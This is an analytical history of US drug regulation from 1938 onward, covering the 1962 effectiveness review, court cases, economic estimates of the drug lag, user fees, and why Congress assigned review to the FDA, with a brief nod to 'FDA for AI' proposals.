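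Dinitrophenol's injuries appeared one at a time over several years rather than in a sudden event, and the pattern of cataracts was not obvious until doctors connected the cases. The victims were adults who wanted to lose weight, so they may have attracted less sympathy than sick children. Mainstream physicians also stopped using the drug on their own, which made a new law seem less urgent. The comparison with the elixir is imperfect, because dinitrophenol probably killed fewer people and certainly did not kill them as quickly.

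In 1952, three years after the antibiotic chloramphenicol went on sale, doctors linked it to aplastic anaemia, a rare and often fatal condition in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The FDA consulted the National Research Council and kept the drug on sale with a stronger warning. Sales fell and later recovered. The drug was valuable against typhoid and other serious infections, so few people wanted to ban it, and the main problem was that doctors also prescribed it for minor illnesses. The government already tested each batch before sale, so the deaths did not expose an obvious gap in the law as the elixir had. Advocates also had no large reform bill like Copeland's to revive.

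Attempts to control drugs that act on the mind show how hard it was to regulate doctors' habits. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* describes repeated but largely unsuccessful attempts by regulators and legislators between 1938 and 1982 to limit the prescription and use of these drugs, despite concern about overuse, side effects and addiction. Even in the summer of 1962, when Congress was unusually willing to strengthen drug law, it left Kennedy's proposed controls on barbiturates and amphetamines out of the bill. The controls had a sponsor and the president's support, but they had little to do with thalidomide. Congress did not pass controls on these drugs until 1965.

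### What two cases can establish

The 1938 and 1962 laws are famous partly because each followed a disaster. Anyone who studies only these two cases will find that laws follow disasters, because the cases were picked that way. A fair test would also include disasters that led to no law and laws that passed without a disaster.

Congress has passed some food and drug laws without a disaster. *History of Federal Regulation* lists four amendments between the 1938 Act and the 1962 amendments, in 1951, 1954, 1958 and 1960. The 1958 amendment extended premarket review to new food additives, requiring firms to show that they were safe before using them. It followed a long congressional investigation into chemicals in food, with no mass poisoning comparable to the elixir. Congress could therefore impose premarket review without a disaster, at least once it had a working model in the 1938 Act.

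The word "disaster" is also a problem, because if historians apply it only to harms that led to a law, the claim that disasters produce laws is true by definition. By the official count, thalidomide harmed few people in the United States, and without the *Post* story Americans might now remember it as a European tragedy. Dinitrophenol reached far more Americans than thalidomide did, but few people would call it a turning point in drug regulation.

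Law and Libecap are more careful about the earlier Act of 1906, comparing three explanations: that it served the public, that it served particular firms, and that officials and journalists used information to promote it. They conclude that all three contributed, and that the press and its allies in government mattered especially for the timing. A similar mix probably explains the 1938 and 1962 laws, though firms' interests seem to have mattered less in 1938. Historians have written much less about prepared bills that failed because no disaster came, so it is hard to estimate how often such bills would have passed without one.

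## How long did the 1962 powers take to work?

The 1962 amendments applied at once to drugs that nobody had yet sold. Drugs already on sale were much harder to deal with. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 new drug applications take effect under a law that required evidence only of safety, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. The agency took until the 1980s to judge the effectiveness of most of them, and it issued its latest such decision in May 2026.

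### The transition rules

Without special rules, many of these drugs would have immediately become illegal, because the FDA had never approved them under the new standard. Section 107(c) of the 1962 Act therefore treated every application in effect on the day before enactment as approved. A firm could keep selling its drug for the uses on the existing label, but it needed proof of effectiveness to add a use. The FDA could not withdraw one of these approvals solely because the evidence of effectiveness was poor until October 1964, which gave firms two years to run the studies they had never done.

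Section 107(c) also had a grandfather clause, which exempted a drug from the effectiveness test if, on the day before enactment, the drug was on sale, experts generally recognised it as safe, and no application covered it. The exemption lasted only while the drug's composition and label stayed the same. It mainly helped over-the-counter remedies made from long-established ingredients. Kefauver thought their sellers should have to support their claims too, but he did not get his way.

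Congress treated the old drugs as approved, so the public bore the burden of delay. A firm with a new drug had to wait for the FDA to approve it, while a firm with an old one could keep selling it until the FDA withdrew approval. To withdraw approval, the agency needed new information about the drug and had to offer the firm a hearing. This was close to the after-the-fact enforcement of the 1906 Act. The important difference was that the FDA could win by showing there was no good evidence that the drug worked, without having to prove it was useless.

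There were also thousands of copies, known as "me-too" drugs. Their makers had never filed an application and relied on the FDA's clearance of the original product. By 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar products for every drug with an application.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The Act did not explicitly tell the FDA to review the old drugs. Herder and Cortez write in *A "DESI" for Devices?* that the agency found its mandate by reading several sections together. The FDA's own history, however, states that the law required the review. Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel, and his co-authors write in a textbook that the Act did not directly require the review but left the FDA no real choice, since the old approvals would otherwise have lasted forever.

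The FDA did not have the staff for such a review. An application filled about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, so the files on 4,000 drugs would have made a pile of more than seven miles. In 1966 the agency's reviewers were fully occupied with the 100 to 200 new applications it was receiving. Herder and Cortez add that FDA officials lacked the standing to tell doctors and companies that familiar medicines did not work.

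In April 1966 the new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The Academy, a private body of leading scientists that advises the government, worked through its research arm, the National Research Council. The FDA and the Academy signed a contract on 17 June, twenty months after the grace period ended. In July the FDA ordered every holder of an application from 1938 to 1962 to submit the drug's formula and dosage form, and the best available data for its medical claims.

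*The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013), a guide to the National Academies' archive, describes how the review worked. A policy committee wrote guidelines, and 180 specialists sat on thirty panels, each covering a field such as allergy, anaesthesia or heart disease. They drew on the company's submission, further evidence they requested from the company, the FDA's files, and the medical literature. They ran no trials of their own. They judged each claim on a drug's label separately and gave it one of six ratings:

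- effective;
- probably effective;
- possibly effective;
- ineffective;
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that joined two or more drugs in set proportions;
- "effective, but", for claims that the panel accepted with a reservation.

The last rating caused enough confusion that in 1971 many panels had to re-evaluate the drugs they had rated that way. The Academy delivered its final report in 1969. Its ratings had no legal force, and the FDA still had to accept or reject each one, publish its conclusion and take action against the drug if necessary.

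### What the panels found

The panels judged about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. According to the Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the panels found that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, which Congress had defined in 1962 as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. They found only 434 drugs, about 11 percent, effective for everything on their labels.

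But the panels rated few drugs completely ineffective. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the federal district court in Delaware said about 7 percent of the drugs were rated ineffective, or ineffective as fixed combinations. Most drugs fell somewhere between wholly effective and wholly ineffective. A drug with good evidence for only one of the five uses on its label, for example, would add four failures to the count of claims even though it was useful.

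An unsupported claim could still be true. Few of the old studies had proper controls, so the panels often could not tell whether a drug worked. The 70 percent figure is best read as a measure of how little the industry had tested its products under the 1938 Act.

FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reproduces the FDA's answer to a congressional committee, in which the agency counted about 3,400 products for human use. By 1984 it had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use. The remaining third either had failed or were still waiting for a decision.

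### Panalba

The first big test of the FDA's power to remove an old drug involved Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. By the company's figures, 23,000 physicians prescribed it regularly, and patients had taken more than 750 million doses. Panalba and its related products brought in about $30 million a year, over 12 percent of Upjohn's drug sales.

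The FDA was in an awkward position because it had certified Panalba as safe and effective in 1956, under a separate part of the law that required the government to certify batches of antibiotics before sale. But thirty infectious disease experts now agreed unanimously that the combination was ineffective for every use on its label. Novobiocin often caused rashes and liver trouble, and the product contained only half the usual dose. Patients were taking the risks of a second antibiotic with no demonstrated benefit.

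The FDA proposed to remove the products on 24 December 1968 and gave Upjohn 30 days to respond, then extended the deadline by 120 days. It issued an order in May 1969. In July a district court in Michigan stopped the order from taking effect until the FDA had dealt properly with Upjohn's objections. The agency heard the company's oral arguments in August and issued a final order in September. Upjohn went to the court of appeals, and the FDA agreed not to enforce the order in the meantime.

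In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, upheld the FDA on every important point. Upjohn argued that the effectiveness standard applied only to drugs the FDA first considered after 1962, but the court found that Congress had plainly meant to include drugs already on sale. Upjohn had submitted 54 documents to support its products, but many were testimonials and none met the standard. The court also held that a firm without any adequate and well-controlled studies was not entitled to a formal hearing.

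The court also accepted the experts' unanimous conclusion, along with other material that had appeared since 1956, as meeting the requirement for new information. That requirement could otherwise have protected most old drugs, since few companies had run fresh trials. The court quoted an earlier ruling that the FDA could rely on a re-evaluation that combined existing clinical experience in a new way. The FDA could therefore withdraw an approval after a panel of outside experts re-examined the old evidence.

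Upjohn lost the case about fourteen months after the FDA's first proposal. It kept selling the products throughout, and at its usual rate it would have sold about $35 million worth. A company in this position had good reason to use every procedure available, even if it expected to lose.

### What "adequate and well-controlled" came to mean

The FDA first defined "adequate and well-controlled" in regulations issued in September 1969, on the same day as its final order against Panalba. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association sued, and the district court in Delaware struck the regulations down because the FDA had not given notice or let anyone comment. The agency published a similar draft in February 1970, considered the comments, and issued the final version on 8 May 1970, more than seven and a half years after Kennedy signed the Act.

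Under the 1970 regulations, the report of a study had to include:

- a clear statement of the study's objectives;
- a way of choosing suitable patients and assigning them to groups that limited bias and made the groups comparable in, for example, age, sex and severity of disease;
- an explanation of how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias in both patients and observers;
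- a comparison with a control, by one of four recognised methods;
- a summary of how the investigators analysed the data, including any statistical methods.

Uncontrolled studies could support well-controlled ones but could not establish a claim on their own. The FDA would ignore isolated case reports and "random experience". It could waive some of the criteria if they did not reasonably apply to a particular study and another method would give acceptable results.

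The manufacturers' association largely accepted these principles for new trials. It objected to applying them to drugs from before 1962, for which it wanted doctors' experience to count. It also asked for more time, arguing that there were too few qualified investigators to retest so many old products. The shortage may well have been real, but the companies had already had a two-year grace period and several more years of sales while the FDA organised its review.

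The industry's lawyers had insisted on the phrase "substantial evidence" in June 1962. The association's main legal argument was that a drug met this standard if a substantial number of experts believed in it, even if most did not. The Delaware court disagreed. It pointed out that Kennedy had called the undefined phrase inadequate in August 1962, and that Congress had then defined it in terms of well-controlled investigations.

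The court called the five criteria minimal requirements for any objective study. It noted that they left the investigator many choices, and that a study could meet all of them and still be bad, for instance if the investigator chose the wrong patients.

The regulations also made hearings much rarer. A firm that wanted one had to identify at least some studies that appeared to meet the criteria. If it had none, the commissioner could withdraw the approval without a hearing. Lawyers compare this to summary judgment, in which a court decides a case without a trial because there is no real dispute about the facts. Without this rule, the FDA might have had to hold a hearing for almost every drug the panels had criticised.

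### The Supreme Court cases of 1973

On 18 June 1973 the Supreme Court decided four cases about the review. The most important concerned Lutrexin, a drug that Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. When the company had applied under the 1938 Act, the FDA told it that the studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but had to let the application take effect.

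In *Hynson*, the Supreme Court approved the FDA's rule on hearings. It thought the agency could not remove all the ineffective drugs if it had to hold a hearing for every drug the panels doubted. It also endorsed the strict standard of evidence and wrote that doctors' beliefs about a drug, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

The company also made an argument that could have undone much of the 1962 law. A drug was "new", and so needed approval, only if experts did not generally recognise it as safe and effective. Hynson wanted to prove this recognition with doctors' testimony and published reports, whatever their quality. If it had succeeded, a firm with no good trials could have escaped the effectiveness test by finding enough experts to vouch for its drug. The Court ruled that general recognition itself had to rest on substantial evidence.

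Yet Hynson won its hearing. *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit ruling that the Supreme Court was reviewing, explains why the company had a better case than Upjohn. The Academy's panel had rated Lutrexin "possibly effective", and no qualified expert had called it ineffective. A former medical director of the FDA thought the company's studies were well controlled. The commissioner found faults in them, such as missing details about how the investigators had chosen patients, but the appeals court thought a hearing was the place to examine those faults. A majority of the Supreme Court agreed that the studies were good enough to justify a hearing. Hynson had also waited more than a year for a hearing, though the FDA's own rules called for one within 90 days, while the agency fought over its regulations in other courts.

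The other three cases closed off ways around the review. *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* concerned products made from an extract of fruit skins. The company argued that the grandfather clause exempted these products, partly because it had stopped filing reports on its applications in 1961 and regarded them as withdrawn. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected only drugs that had never been subject to new-drug regulation, so a firm could not gain the exemption by abandoning its application. Copies of a drug covered by an application were not exempt either, whoever made them. Otherwise, identical copies could have stayed on sale after the FDA removed the original.

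In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1973), makers of such copies wanted a district court to decide whether their products were new drugs. The Supreme Court sent the question to the FDA first, because answering it required scientific expertise, and left the courts to review the agency's decision. In *CIBA Corp. v. Weinberger*, the FDA's order withdrawing the company's drug had already become final, and the company could not start again in a district court.

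These rulings let the FDA deal with an original drug and all its copies in one proceeding. In *Hynson*, the Court warned that separate court cases over each copy would have brought back the "rather primitive" enforcement of the 1906 Act. The Court decided *Hynson* almost eleven years after Congress changed the law.

### Decisions still open in 2026

After 1973, the FDA still had to reach a final decision on each group of products. If it found a drug effective, the maker had to get its old safety approval updated, and the makers of copies had to apply for their own approval. If it found the evidence lacking, it had to offer a hearing before it could order the drug and its copies off the market.

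The agency calls this work the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI, and has closed most of the proceedings. Its page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on 27 May 2026 about tablets that combined oestrogens with androgens, a case whose original docket number dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including ones on amphetamines, extended-release nitroglycerin, and Donnatal, which combines a barbiturate with an antispasmodic. The FDA lets products stay on sale while their proceedings are open, so the presumption that Congress created in 1962 still favours the sellers of these medicines.

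It would be unfair to judge the whole review by these few remaining cases. The FDA could act against many drugs soon after it received the panels' reports, and it announced hundreds of withdrawals. But much of the delay was avoidable. Congress set a deadline for firms to produce evidence but not for the FDA to judge it, and it provided no simple procedure for removing thousands of products at once. After the grace period ended, the agency spent almost two years finding someone to do the review, then several more years defending its right to act on the results.

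The meaning of the 1962 standard can also change while its wording stays the same. Herder and Cortez report that many studies have found the FDA applying a lower bar for new drugs than it once did, although the agency denies this. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told the FDA to consider less traditional study designs. The FDA now approves some promising drugs early and expects firms to finish further studies while the drugs are on sale. Those studies often take years, and the agency rarely threatens a fine or withdrawal when they are late or fail to confirm that the drug works.

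Herder and Cortez blame this partly on inadequate legal powers and resources, and partly on how the FDA is organised. The divisions that approve drugs have more influence than those that monitor them afterwards, which makes it harder for the agency to revisit its earlier decisions. In the 1960s it used outside experts for that job.

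## Did stronger review do more good than harm?

Drug applications came to contain far more evidence after 1938. That year the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to sell an adrenaline preparation. One of its applications in 1958 had 430 pages, and its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine filled 167 volumes. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) cites these figures in an account of how Washington received the first economic criticism of the 1962 amendments. The extra testing cost money and took years, during which most patients could not get the drug. By the early 1970s some economists and pharmacologists thought the amendments were doing more harm than good.

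### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can err by approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous or useless, or by delaying or blocking one that would have helped, and either error can kill people. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that "you are choosing one set of deaths and suffering" against another.

The public notices the harm from approving a dangerous drug much more easily than the harm from delaying or rejecting a useful one. A dangerous drug has victims whom journalists can photograph, and their families can testify against the official who approved it. Someone who dies for lack of a drug usually looks like any other victim of the disease. Seidman compares this with mining, where a country will spend almost any sum to rescue one trapped miner but much less per life on preventing accidents.

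Officials respond to this difference. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said that hearings criticising drug approvals had been too frequent to count, but that the agency could find none in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

Patients can sometimes draw attention to a delay if they know that a drug exists, but they cannot campaign for a drug that no firm ever developed. Sodium valproate, a treatment for epilepsy, went on sale in Switzerland about six years before it did in the United States. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the audit agency of Congress, describes how the Epilepsy Foundation of America pressed the FDA to get the manufacturer to apply.

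### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers to show how much evidence a reviewer should want before approving a drug. Suppose 1,000 patients a year would take the drug. If it works, they gain *B* years of healthy life in total. If it doesn't, they lose *H* years to side effects. After the trials so far, the reviewer thinks the drug works with probability *p*. Approval does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, so *p* has to be above *H* / (*B* + *H*).

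| Drug | Gain if it works (*B*) | Loss if it does not (*H*) | Approve if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug, mild side effects | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Cancer drug, severe side effects | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Sleeping pill, mild side effects | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Sleeping pill, severe side effects | 100 | 900 | 90% |

Suppose *p* is 70 percent and one more trial, lasting a year, would settle whether the drug works. If the FDA approves the milder cancer drug at once, each year's patients gain 0.7 × 900 − 0.3 × 100 = 600 healthy years on average. If it waits, the first year's patients miss out on those 600 years. Each later year's patients gain 630 on average, because the FDA will approve the drug only if it works. The trial adds only 30 to each later year's gain, so making up for the delay would take twenty years. For the more dangerous sleeping pill, immediate approval gives 0.7 ×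 100 − 0.3 × 900 = −200, so the FDA should wait.

A single standard of proof will therefore be too strict for some drugs or too lax for others. Regulators usually want a trial that a useless drug would have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an estimate that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent.

Reviewers using this formula may badly misjudge the numbers they enter. When Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, nobody at the FDA knew that it could harm a fetus, so a reviewer would have entered a small *H* and approved the drug too readily.

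### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the costs and benefits of the 1962 law, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient no one had sold before. Firms introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs firms would have introduced without the amendments, using a model in which they develop more drugs when demand for medicine grows. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to earlier changes in demand, such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then projected this relationship forward and attributed the whole gap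 between the projection and the actual number to the law. Hooper and Henderson report that the actual number was 61 percent below his projection. This implies that he expected about 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as the earlier average, so simply comparing the years before and after 1962 gives nearly the same answer.

Fewer drugs might not matter if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested whether they were. If manufacturers had been deceiving doctors, he reasoned, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors found out that it did not work. But he found little difference between demand shortly after a drug's introduction and demand four years later. Judgments by hospitals, state welfare agencies' expert panels and the American Medical Association also suggested that less than 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective both before and after 1962. Peltzman concluded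 that the law had worked like an "arbitrary marketing quota", keeping out good and bad drugs alike.

He then valued these changes using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The estimated net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year.

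Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had not so far made drugs much safer or prevented any extraordinary medical advance. But he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new drugs sooner.

Peltzman's evidence on drug quality is the weakest part of his study, because doctors can rarely tell from their own patients whether a drug works. The ineffective antibiotic Panalba was still selling well more than ten years after its launch, so it would have passed his test of demand. The expert judgments are better evidence, and they roughly match the review of older drugs, which rated few products completely ineffective but found most claims unproven.

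### The replies

The staff of Senator Gaylord Nelson's 1973 hearings openly hoped to refute Peltzman and his supporters. The FDA's witnesses pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Peltzman already knew this, which was one reason he had modelled demand instead of just comparing averages. He found that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed with the amendments, and the FDA did not address this finding.

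The agency also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the law had removed only trivial ones. Peltzman replied that "important" was subjective and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change. Sales figures support him. According to Grabowski and colleagues, chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 percent of prescription-drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5 percent for those introduced from 1967 to 1971. If firms had stopped launching only minor products, the share should have fallen much less.

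Nelson repeatedly asked Peltzman to name one significant drug sold in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said he was no pharmacologist and could not list drugs that nobody had developed. An FDA official testified that Americans lacked no important drug "known to be safe and effective". This argument was nearly circular, because the FDA decided what was known. The two heart drugs suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the American alternative, but doctors discovered other side effects after the drugs went on sale in Britain.

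The best objection to Peltzman is that several other things changed at about the same time. Chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and the FDA noted that England, France and Germany were also getting fewer new drugs. Toxicologists had developed more thorough and expensive tests, which firms might have used even if no law had required them. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Lebergott thought firms would have attempted fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's model included none of these causes, so he attributed all their effects to regulation.

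### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of the American law from these other causes. British firms faced the same scientific problems and the same fear of another thalidomide. In 1963, Britain started reviewing the safety of new drugs before they were sold, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new chemical entities that American laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending fell from 0.232 to 0.039, or about sixfold. In Britain, the same measure fell from 0.408 to 0.144, or about threefold. If American research productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, something specific to the United States cut it roughly in half again.

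They also tested this with a regression. They assumed that, without the amendments, American productivity would have fallen by 15 percent a year after 1960, as British productivity did, and looked for a further drop starting in 1962. The drop they found was equivalent to multiplying the average cost of a new drug by 2.3, though other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8. They concluded that the amendments had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug, but that this explained only a little over a third of the total increase.

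This method is more convincing than Peltzman's, but the British data include only two years before 1962, and the regression cannot separate the law's effect from anything else that changed only in the United States at that time. British firms also developed drugs for the American market, so the amendments probably reduced their productivity too, which would make the estimate too low.

### The drug lag

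*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared which drugs went on sale in the two countries, and when, from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many arrived first in Britain. People soon called the American delay the "drug lag".

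A country that approves drugs later than others can avoid a harmful one by luck, as the United States did with thalidomide, so Wardell, a pharmacologist, also examined the individual drugs. He judged that most should have been available to Americans and that Britain had suffered only a little more harm from side effects. Econlib cites his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives because nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, arrived five years late.

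Wardell wanted to keep drug regulation but rely more on monitoring drugs after they went on sale, while Peltzman thought Congress should repeal the amendments. The FDA took Wardell more seriously because he discussed particular drugs. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing no important drugs, and called some lag an "inevitable result" of the law's standards.

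Some of the lag came from individual reviewers rather than the law. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had blocked heart medicines. The agency approved no new heart medicines between 1968 and 1972. Managers then reorganised the work and moved several sceptical reviewers. A government report later found that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but that industry did not control the agency.

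The lag continued after Britain adopted its own effectiveness requirement. *The drug lag* (1989) counted 114 drugs that reached Britain first between 1977 and 1987, and 41 that reached the United States first. Britain was 5.1 years ahead for respiratory drugs but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade studied.

GAO's comparison of approval times for 14 important drugs helps to explain why. The United States and the five other countries studied all required proof of both safety and effectiveness. Approval took an average of 23 months in the United States, 12 in Switzerland and 5 in the United Kingdom, although Sweden took 28. The FDA's parent department objected that the sample favoured drugs other countries had approved first, and that GAO had not considered whether faster review would be riskier.

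GAO's findings about the FDA's own files are harder to dismiss. The FDA approved only one of the 132 applications from 1975 within the 180 days Congress had allowed. In a sample of 25 approved drugs, the review of chemistry and manufacturing took about 17 months, nine months longer than the medical and animal reviews. The slowest step in these cases was therefore one that Congress had introduced in 1938, not the judgment of effectiveness. Nearly half the reviewers GAO interviewed waited for their colleagues to finish before telling a firm what was wrong with its application.

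British officials said they could accept less extensive trials because they trusted their system for detecting harm after a drug went on sale. Doctors and dentists in Britain sent in about as many reports of side effects as those in the United States, which had six times as many doctors and dentists.

### Safety review and effectiveness review

The 1938 safety review was already in force throughout the years Peltzman used as his baseline, so his study is not evidence against that review, though it is often used against drug regulation in general. Firms introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year during the baseline period. They might have introduced more without the review, but it clearly did not prevent rapid innovation.

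Safety review may have reduced research productivity in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues' main estimate was a drop of about 30 percent after review began in 1963, but with only eleven years of data, they could not distinguish this from no effect.

The benefits of safety review are easier to see. Safety review would almost certainly have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide, and it only narrowly kept thalidomide off the American market.

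Effectiveness review is harder to judge, partly because Congress introduced it together with affirmative approval and new controls on human testing. The estimate that the amendments doubled the cost of a drug covers all of these changes. Hooper and Henderson attribute the higher cost mainly to the time and expense of proving effectiveness. They report that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. Effectiveness trials are expensive, but a law passed in 1962 cannot by itself explain why costs kept rising so fast for another fifty years.

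Higher costs also affected which drugs firms developed and who developed them. A company may never recover the cost of large trials of a drug for a rare disease. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

The effectiveness requirement also had benefits. It led the FDA to remove hundreds of older products that had no good evidence for them. Peltzman's estimate that it prevented $100 million a year in waste is probably too low, because it depends on doctors noticing that a drug does not work. He also counted the limits on manufacturers' claims as a loss of information, but the same law made firms run controlled trials, which gave doctors much better information than advertisements had.

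Nobody has a good count of the harm that effectiveness review prevented. Hooper and Henderson say they know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that 44 percent of applications submitted from 1987 to 1992 were still unapproved in May 1995. Some of those drugs would have been useless or dangerous, but others may have been good drugs that their makers abandoned.

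The amendments very probably reduced the number of new drugs in their first decade. It is much less certain that they did more harm than good, because estimates of their overall effect treat what doctors prescribed as a measure of what helped patients. An economist on a government review panel in the 1970s thought the evidence could not support a firm judgment either way.

### User fees and faster review

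In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress tried to speed up review without lowering the standard of evidence. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines. The goals were six months for drugs that promised a clear improvement and twelve months for others. Congress shortened the twelve-month goal to ten months in 1997. Missing a deadline exposes the FDA to criticism, but it no longer puts the drug on sale, as it did under the 1938 Act.

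KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees don't explain all of the improvement. GAO, which grouped drugs by year of application, found that approval times had already fallen from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 21 months for those submitted in 1991, before the law passed. By 1994 the FDA was also faster than its British counterpart, with a median time of 18 months for drugs with new active ingredients, compared with 30 months in the United Kingdom.

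Critics feared that reviewers would approve unsafe drugs to meet the deadlines. FDA historian Daniel Carpenter tested this in a 2008 study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports their finding that approvals after 1992 bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were about three times as likely as others to later leave the market, and at least twice as likely to receive the FDA's most severe warning.

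Drugs that are hard to evaluate might both take longer to review and cause more safety problems later. The researchers checked several signs of this, such as whether the drug was the first of its kind, and found no difference. But the FDA challenged their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" severe warnings, but said the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the corrected analysis still found a link, although the rate of safety problems among the other drugs rose from 3 to 5 percent.

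Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in a later study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study contained clear data errors and ignored other obvious explanations. Even if Carpenter is right, his comparison shows only that decisions made just before a deadline are worse than others, not that drugs as a whole became more dangerous after 1992.

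*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by speeding access to drugs, and lost at most 56,000 through harm from unsafe ones. The estimate of harm is deliberately pessimistic. It includes every drug that firms submitted under the fee laws and that later left the market for safety reasons, and it assumes that none of these drugs helped anyone. The estimate of benefit is less solid than it sounds, because the researchers converted the economic value of earlier sales into years of life instead of counting patients who lived longer. Like Peltzman, they relied on the market to measure what a drug is worth. Still, the gap is large enough that faster review probably did more good than harm.

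Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, applies this kind of analysis to more recent changes. He finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 discouraged some innovation, but that consumers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced innovation. He also argues that earlier studies missed a harm of delay, because patients waiting for an approved drug often turn to treatments that the FDA does not regulate and that may be unsafe or useless.

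The largest benefit Mulligan estimates comes from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, which improved health and helped the economy recover. Hooper and Henderson say that about 160 million Americans had received at least one dose before any vaccine got full approval, and they argue from this that people do not need the FDA's certificate of effectiveness. But the manufacturers had tested the vaccines in large controlled trials before the FDA authorised their emergency use. The vaccines are therefore a better argument for faster review than for dropping the requirement to prove effectiveness.

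## Why did Congress build on the FDA, and when has it created a new agency instead?

In 1938 Congress gave the job of reviewing drugs before sale to the FDA, an existing agency in the Department of Agriculture that had never done this before. People who call for an "FDA for AI", a phrase that the AI Now Institute traces through proposals made since 2017, often want a new agency instead.

Congress had other options. The National Institute of Health, as it was then called, had more experience with premarket review, because it licensed vaccines and antitoxins under the 1902 law. The American Medical Association's council had been giving its seal of approval to medicines since 1905. Congress could also have set up a new bureau.

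### What the FDA already had

In 1937 the FDA had the field staff who tracked down the elixir and thirty years of experience preparing court cases. It also had a bill, and Cavers recalls that FDA officials contributed most of the ideas in the first version.

In November 1937, when Agriculture Secretary Wallace asked for new drugs to be licensed, Congress could add licensing to a bill that already made his department responsible for enforcement. Choosing another agency would have required a separate law and probably another political fight. This was perhaps the most important reason Congress chose the FDA, and it had little to do with how well suited the agency was to the work.

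The agency also had allies in Congress, including Senator Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman. Chapman ran twelve days of hearings on the bill in 1935. He had looked into the products that the industry's witnesses represented, and he politely questioned the witnesses about what he had found.

Within two months of the new law's passage, FDA officials had begun to identify drugs, including the sulfas, that no label could make safe for patients to use on their own, according to *Part III* of the agency's official history. They decided that these drugs needed a doctor's prescription. Congress did not settle the line between prescription and over-the-counter drugs until 1951.

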